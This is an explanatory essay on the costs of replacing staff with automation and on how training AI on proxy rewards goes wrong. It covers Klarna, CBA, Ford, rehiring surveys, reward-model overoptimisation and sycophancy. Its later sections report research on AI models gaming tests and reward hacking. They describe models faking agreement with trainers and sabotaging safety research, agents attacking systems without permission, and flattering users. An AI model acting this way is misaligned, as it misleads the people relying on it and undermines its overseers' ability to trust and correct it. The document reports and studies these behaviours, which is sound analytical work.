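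An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks context. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but she has no time to do that. A call-centre agent has a milder version of the problem when a chatbot fails after a quarter of an hour and transfers an angry customer to her with no account of what it has already tried.

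The harm can take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A firm that automates could see good results until its experienced staff retire. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

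### Klarna's cost-cutting and its partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer-service assistant in early 2024. By Klarna's figures, which its supplier OpenAI published, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the time customers needed to resolve an enquiry from 11 minutes to under two. Repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profits that year.

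Klarna clearly looked at more than cost, but some of these measures are hard to interpret. If the assistant kept the easy questions and human agents got the rest, equal satisfaction might mean that the assistant served its customers worse than a human agent would have. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person.

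In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised this work, and that the result was lower quality. He said customers would always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the new scheme for flexible, remote agents had only two people in it at the time. Siemiatkowski hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already hired through other companies. He also expected the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Many people nonetheless took his remarks as an admission that automation had failed.

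Klarna disputes that it reversed course, and it claims, according to Forkast, that the assistant now does the work of more than 800 people. Klarna (2026) said that from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2025 its revenue grew by 104 per cent, while operating expenses fell by 8 per cent and headcount by 49 per cent. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much customer service contributed or whether better service would have kept more customers. But they make it hard to believe that Klarna had to undo its automation. It seems to have restored some human service where it had cut too far. Siemiatkowski has since called human service "a VIP thing", according to ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement*, so some of it may be reserved for customers who pay more.

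### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

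The bank reversed the job cuts in August. It told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It also said it had apologised to the staff, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

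The saving looks doubtful even on the bank's own figure. If each of the 45 people spent 30 hours a week on calls, that is 1,350 hours in total. Avoiding 2,000 calls a week would free that much time only if each call lasted about 40 minutes. At six minutes a call, it would free 200 hours, which is the work of fewer than seven people. The bot may have saved time in other ways, and the bank may have had other reasons to expect less work, but whoever booked the saving should have done this calculation.

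The bank kept the bot and did not say that it had failed. The 45 jobs were under 2 per cent of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre jobs. The case is better evidence of a staffing mistake than of the limits of AI, and the bank might not have corrected the mistake so quickly without a union and a tribunal.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford had problems because its software lacked knowledge that nobody had put into it. In June 2026 its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the carmaker had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. That number includes promotions, according to IBTimes UK. The engineers train younger staff, look for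 likely faults before a part reaches the factory, and have reprogrammed AI tools that weren't working.

Ford's executives did not say that AI had replaced these engineers. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. The requirements evidently left out much of what engineers learn from faults in several generations of cars. A firm that lets such people leave before it automates may lose the knowledge it needs to automate well.

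Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 JD Power Initial Quality Survey, which covers the first three months of ownership, but it remained the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because many involve older cars, but it is too early to judge long-term quality. The ranking also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers, because Ford made other changes over the same three years, including using more AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system of more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that warns workers about faulty connections before a part moves down the line.

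### What the rehiring surveys can tell us

Several surveys suggest that many employers regret replacing people with AI. The sponsors all sell services to employers who are hiring or reorganising.

| Sponsor and its business | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, staffing | Nearly 2,000 US hiring managers, 2026 | 32% of those who cut a role because of AI have refilled it or a similar one |
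| Robert Half, staffing | 1,365 Canadian hiring managers | 34%, on the same basis |
| Orgvue, workforce planning | Over 1,000 senior business leaders, 2025 | 39% had cut staff because of AI, and 55% of those called it the wrong decision |
| SHL, talent assessment | Over 1,000 workers in each of the US and the UK, June–July 2026 | 19.1% of US workers said AI had cost them a job and their employer had asked them back |

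People Matters also reports Orgvue's March 2026 finding that 32 per cent of organisations that dismissed staff because of AI later had to rehire. The Canadian figures and Orgvue's 2025 results come from Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a result false, and Robert Half says an independent firm conducts its surveys, although Robert Half develops them itself. Press reports of the American result also differ, with TechSpot giving 29 per cent instead of 32 and applying it to all the companies surveyed, including those that never cut a role.

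The SHL figure can't be right for the whole country. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1 per cent would be some 30 million people. According to ETV Bharat, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, and 121,401 in 2026 by October. The firm counts only announced cuts, but for SHL's figure to be right, it would have to be missing more than 99 in every 100 jobs lost to AI. SHL's respondents may have been unusual, or may have understood "replaced by AI" very loosely.

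The employer surveys are more plausible, but rehiring was common before AI. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports data from the analytics firm Visier on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3 per cent of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, a rate that had been fairly stable since 2018 despite a recent rise. If each person has that chance independently, an employer who lays off seven people has a 32 per cent chance of rehiring at least one of them, whatever the reason for the layoffs. Survey questions about whether a manager has refilled any role also count a firm that refilled three of 100 jobs the same as one that refilled all 100.

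Firms may also rehire because demand has grown, rather than because the software fell short. In the American Robert Half survey, 40 per cent of those who refilled roles said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, but 39 per cent mentioned rising demand. A firm whose AI works well may grow and need more people.

The original cuts may have had little to do with AI. In a Resume.org survey reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, about six in ten companies admitted presenting layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because it sounded better. Only 9 per cent said AI had fully replaced certain roles. When a firm that overhired in 2021 cuts jobs, blames AI and later refills some of them, the surveys count this as a failure of automation.

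These surveys can therefore show that many managers think they cut too much. Finding out whether automation failed in general would require comparing firms that automated with similar firms that did not, and tracking costs, customers and staff at both. A Gartner study comes slightly closer because it looked at returns. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the companies Gartner surveyed had reduced their workforce, but that cuts did not correlate with higher returns. This is a reason to doubt the promised savings, but not evidence that the cuts made returns worse.

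### Helping agents is different from replacing them

The best evidence for AI in customer support concerns software that advised human agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

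The company didn't assign the assistant at random, but comparing each agent's work before and after she received it rules out many other explanations. The result is still little evidence of what would happen without the agents. The assistant had learned from their past conversations, including the best agents' methods, and a person checked every suggestion before a customer saw it. If the company had removed the agents, it would also have lost its source of answers to new problems. The 15 per cent measures the effect of giving agents an assistant, so it doesn't justify replacing the whole team.

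Most firms seem to have been more cautious about replacing staff with AI. TechSpot reports that only 20 per cent of 321 customer-service leaders in an October 2025 Gartner survey had reduced their headcount because of AI. Fortune (2026) mentions a report in which Google researchers found that people mostly used AI as a collaborative tool. These findings may soon be out of date as the software improves.

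Automating a whole job can also work, and sometimes the change lasts. In the twentieth century, telephone companies installed dialling equipment to replace the operators who connected local calls, and never brought the operators back. Connecting calls was most of what those operators did, customers could dial for themselves, and a wrong number was obvious at once. Klarna's assistant may do well for similar reasons, since many of its customers only want to know whether a refund has arrived. Replacing the person who handles disputed debts would be much riskier, because a mistake might go unnoticed until the customer had paid.

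### Whether people lose skill

*Cognitive capacity in the age of AI*, an essay by alexbaxter1 that presents no data, argues that handing routine mental work to AI could make people less creative. Simple tasks such as washing up let the mind wander, it argues, and new ideas often come at such times. If AI takes over planning and summarising, people might have more time for creative work but fewer chances for their minds to wander. But summarising a report takes more concentration than washing up, so someone who no longer has to do it may have more time for her mind to wander. A more convincing worry is that she will understand the report less well if she doesn't write the summary herself.

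Some evidence suggests that people lose skill when they work alongside automation. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the main precancerous type in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the few months afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

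In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. A firm that checks only whether its staff can still perform a procedure could easily miss a decline in these thinking skills.

The effect on skill also depends on how people use the software. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but 17 per cent worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of learning among support agents, who still worked faster than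 before when their assistant was temporarily down. The agents had been handling every conversation themselves, whereas students with the ordinary chatbot could copy its answers. An agent who sees only the cases a chatbot can't solve gets no practice with the ordinary ones.

### How to test a saving before booking it

A company can learn a good deal about what automation would lose by running a trial before it abolishes any jobs. It could assign customers at random to reach either a chatbot or a human agent first, and keep each customer in the same group throughout. Customers in the chatbot group should still be able to ask for a person. The company should give existing staff the same guarantee of work whichever group they serve, since people who expect to lose their jobs may leave early or serve customers badly.

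The trial should count results per customer, because a chatbot can change the number and type of conversations. Repeat contacts show whether the first answer worked, as long as the company includes calls, emails and branch visits. Fewer repeat contacts can also mean that people have given up, so the company needs to track complaints and how many customers leave. Agents who get only difficult cases may resign more often, so the trial should measure staff departures too. This needs a separate comparison between teams or sites, because the same agents may serve both groups of customers.

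Suppose an insurer spends £10 per customer each year on human service and could spend £7 on a chatbot instead. Each customer who leaves costs it £300 in future profit, so the £3 saving disappears if one extra customer in 100 leaves. If 10 per cent normally leave each year, a trial comparing the two services would need about 15,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 11 per cent. The trial would also have to run for a full year so that every customer reaches a renewal date.

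A third group should get human agents with an AI assistant. If the assistant made the insurer's agents 15 per cent more productive, as it did at the software company, human service would cost about £8.70 per customer, excluding the software. Replacing the agents would then save only another £1.70, and losing six more customers in every 1,000 would cancel that saving. Detecting a difference that small would take about 45,000 customers in each group. A smaller insurer would have to rely more on complaints and repeat contacts, and could have a few experienced agents read a random sample of the chatbot's conversations to look for problems that customers had not noticed yet.

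## How training an AI on a proxy reward goes wrong

The language model behind an insurer's chatbot is trained on a proxy before the insurer sets any targets for it. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply to a customer with a flooded kitchen, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their judgements. They then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. For tasks such as programming, the reward can come from an automatic test.

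### From human comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, they train the reward model to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. The usual formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

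If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2 points, the figure is 88 per cent.

Developers can use the score in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

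People comparing answers to train a reward model may choose one that only looks right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The reward model is also trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it may learn the wrong pattern. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may learn to reward length itself. This does little harm until the AI being trained on this reward produces answers longer than any in that data.

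*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a trained model would miss its objective even if the developers had specified it perfectly. The model may be too small to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best solution available. A badly chosen objective adds a fourth source of error.

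### True reward rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation continues. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored its answers with the gold model.

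They measured optimisation pressure by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to give it than the old one, then average over the new model's answers. If the new model gives only half of the old model's answers, each twice as often as before, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance. They found that the gold score followed

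- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of answers, n, determines the distance.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true reward |
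|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the true reward peaks at d = 2, where the developer picks the best of 147 answers. Picking the best of 1,000 loses only 5 per cent of the gain, and losing all of it takes 24 million answers, at d = 4. With the same α and β, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of about 20 and returns to zero at about 55. These larger distances do not make reinforcement learning safer, because it moves the model much further than best-of-n selection does for the same improvement.

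Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons gave higher true rewards, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

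The fall in true reward shows that random error was not the only problem. If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the true reward would have kept rising, just as an applicant's expected ability rises with their test score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

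The gold model made the experiment affordable but hid some errors. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, for example, a gold model trained on their choices will give the wrong answer a higher score, and that score is what the experiment uses as the measure of true quality. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

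### How much optimisation the data can support

Later methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using another AI model's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

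The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal curve. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller quantity, the developer could gain by optimising further. Otherwise, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

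Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the maximum gain only slowly. In the simplest case, where p is 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and at most 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by 38 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the highest true reward grew very slowly with the amount of data, even when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's own ranking. A formula using the logarithm fitted almost as well as one using the square root of the logarithm, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact rule. The experiment used selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and nobody has tested the rule with human judges and full training.

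Comparisons collected during training may help more than a larger set collected beforehand. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, reinforcement learning over a distance of 20 gains about 5 points of true reward. Suppose the developers instead stop every 5 units of distance, collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model. Each of the four stages then gains about 3 points, for a total of about 12. This calculation, which follows one by Gao and colleagues, assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

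### When a penalty on distance helps

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so that a change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. Kwa and colleagues found that this protects the true goal if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Extreme errors are then so rare that a model would need to change a great deal to raise its score through them alone, and the way to raise the score with the least penalty includes giving better answers. In their mathematical model, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

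A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one worthless answer a score of 1,000,000, and the starting model gives this answer once in a billion times. Training raises its frequency to once in 10,000. The average score rises by 100, but customers get no better service. The penalty is tiny because the other 9,999 answers in every 10,000 are as before, which keeps the KL divergence to about 0.001. If scores followed a normal distribution, a once-in-a-billion score would be only about 6 standard deviations above average, so the same change would raise the average by just 0.0006 standard deviations.

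Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, but the text they found would not have helped a model cheat the penalty. These results make heavy tails less of a worry, but gold scores still fell in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, so the answers it overrates most tend to be bad. Their guarantee does not cover this case. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping the training early.

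Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. A share-trading program with capped rewards would get the same reward for losing a thousand pounds as for losing a million if both losses were beyond the cap.

### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards on some squares. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy. This figure does not measure how often the same thing happens in commercial training.

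The fall in true reward has a geometric explanation. The possible ways of behaving form a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which to move. The shape is like a walled field where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east. A woman following the proxy walks north-east, and at first both rewards increase. Then she reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. Walking along it still raises the proxy, but it also takes her south, which lowers the true reward.

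Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early, and prove that it avoids the fall in true reward. Suppose the walker knows only that the true reward points within 45 degrees of the proxy. While she walks north-east, her direction is at most 45 degrees from the true reward, so she must be gaining. The direction along the wall is 65 degrees from the proxy and could be as much as 110 degrees from the true reward. Following the wall could therefore reduce the true reward, so she stops. If the true reward was in fact only 10 degrees from the proxy, she has missed some improvement by stopping.

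A developer also needs to know how wrong the proxy can be. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know this, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that optimisation needs a limit on principle. Gao and colleagues' laboratory results weaken the claim a little, because they predicted part of a curve before measuring it, but they had a gold model to check against. A developer whose only gold standard is human judgement can ask people to check samples and stop optimising when their ratings fall, but that may be too late if the harm is hard to see.

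### When passing the test is the reward

Automatic tests can replace the reward model, which avoids its errors. A program that passes every test gets the reward, regardless of its style. But tests cover only some of what the program should do, so a model can engage in *reward hacking*, the AI version of gaming, by learning to pass them without solving the problem.

Researchers studying this problem often can't tell how many of a model's solutions are real. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built tasks where they could check separately whether a solution passed the tests and whether its mathematics was correct. They first trained models on worked examples. The models learned to cheat when as few as 1 per cent of these examples involved cheating, and later reinforcement learning made them cheat more, including on other kinds of task. A developer who trains a model on examples from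 another model could therefore unknowingly teach it to cheat.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to game coding rewards. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their trainers' aims, although the training had not directly rewarded any of this. Researchers call this kind of spread from one narrow habit to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

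The most reliable remedy in the study was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable in this case. The models still cheated on the tests, but they did not develop the other misconduct. This may be because a model trained to cheat against its instructions also learns to be the kind of system that does forbidden things, whereas a model with permission to cheat would not learn this.

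Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model and 103 coding problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong. They gave the model hints about the loopholes, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would find them alone. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, while models trained with the loopholes closed did not. Inoculation prompting again prevented most of this wider misalignment.

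They also tried to give a model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Its answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged, but they were a poor guide to what it would learn from cheating. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without reading the documents.

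Other results on inoculation are less encouraging. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) partly reproduced the Anthropic study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny report that this work found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that developers may find it hard to choose a good prompt beforehand. Where developers can find the loopholes, closing them is safer.

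A larger experiment found narrower misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 real training tasks that they knew could be cheated on. In simulated security tests, the model attacked computer systems it had no permission to touch to get the answers, which it had never done before this training. But where nothing was grading it, the trained model appeared to behave well, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of the sabotage that the 2025 study had reported.

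OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model's pursuit of what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. It reports that, at some stage of training, several leading models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. Ordinary tests of behaviour may miss reward-seeking, because a model that behaves well whenever good behaviour scores well will pass them.

The security tests resembled a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents of this kind. Their experiment shows that reward hacking in training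 can produce similar behaviour, but they did not examine how OpenAI had trained its agents.

### When nobody can say what the score is

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

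The three figures come from different ways of counting cheated attempts, and none of these is neutral. Anyone who quotes one figure alone is therefore also choosing how to treat cheating. Counting cheated attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may underrate it, since it might have managed the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving them out would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. METR said its June figures were not robust, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

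A benchmark can mislead even when the model does not cheat. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training.

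These two faults can combine. If a test wrongly rejects every correct solution except the official one, a model that remembers the official solution will still pass, so a higher score may reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, raised doubts about that benchmark too, so replacement benchmarks also need to be checked.

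### Where the comparison with staff fails

A call-centre agent who hangs up on callers to finish more calls and an AI model that passes tests without solving the problem both exploit what the measure leaves out. The omitted qualities are at risk in both cases, which is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies. Independent checks, better tests and less pressure can help with both problems.

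But a bonus gives the agent a reason to change what she does, while training changes the model itself. She already had her own views about helping people, and they may stop her from cheating even when it would earn her more. A model's tendencies come largely from training, so rewarding it for cheating can weaken the tendencies that would have restrained it. Training is more like the client's choice of the cheapest contractors, which spread hurried service without any contractor changing its behaviour.

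Crowding out is also hard to apply to AI models, because it depends on how people interpret a payment or a rule, and the experiments on reward hacking do not show that a model resents its reward. Inoculation prompting would be ill-suited to managing people. If a manager told her call-centre agents that hanging up on callers was acceptable this month, more of them would probably do it, and some would continue afterwards.

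A model can also cheat on a larger scale than a person. One call-centre agent's trick affects only her own callers, and her colleagues may disapprove of it. A model can make many thousands of attempts in training, so it is more likely to find a rare loophole, and every copy of the finished model will have the same habit. But a developer who discovers the cheating can go back to a version of the model saved before it began, close the loophole and train again. Wells Fargo could lower its sales quotas, but it could not return its branch staff to how they were before the quotas.

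## What AI systems do when scored on approval, engagement or profit

A developer who suspects that a model has cheated on a programming test can run the program to see whether it works, but advice is harder to check. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding and it says she was, she may click thumbs-up within seconds, which records *approval*. If she returns the next evening to talk more, the company records *engagement*, meaning how often and how long people use a product. If she renews her subscription, it records revenue. None of these figures measures how the advice affected her relationship with her sister over the following year.

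Approval and engagement measure a person's immediate response, and profit measures the firm's return. All three often rise when a product helps people, so companies have good reason to track them. But they can also rise when a product does harm that appears later, and by then people may not connect the harm with the product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model more prone to *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed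 the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

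Adding a new signal can change which replies training favours, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If user feedback counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply wins by 6.8 to 5.4. If it counts for more than a third, the flattering reply wins, and training makes replies like it more common.

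OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. It had also tried the new version on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The trial users seemed to like it. But the trial data were much like the feedback that had helped to cause the problem, so they were unlikely to reveal it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

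OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. Neither account measures how well these changes worked. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes in the update, so the episode is weaker evidence against user feedback than people often assume.

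### What flattering answers do to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the answers of 11 AI models with human ones. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They also took the poster's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The human figure for these posts is zero because the researchers chose them for their unfavourable verdicts. This exaggerates the gap, since a second group of readers would probably have excused a few of the posters.

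The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with either a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 per cent. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference, nor did telling people that the advice came from a person.

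These results come from asking people just after a conversation what they would do, but some may have apologised the following week. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for longer, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

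People with the sycophantic AI ended up nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral AI, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, as a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, so the AI had not replaced their company. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to comparison, because people with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people they knew.

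Flattery can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In the experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default behaviour raised their confidence but brought them no closer to the rule. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices solve problems, and the less sycophantic one corrected more of the novices' wrong beliefs.

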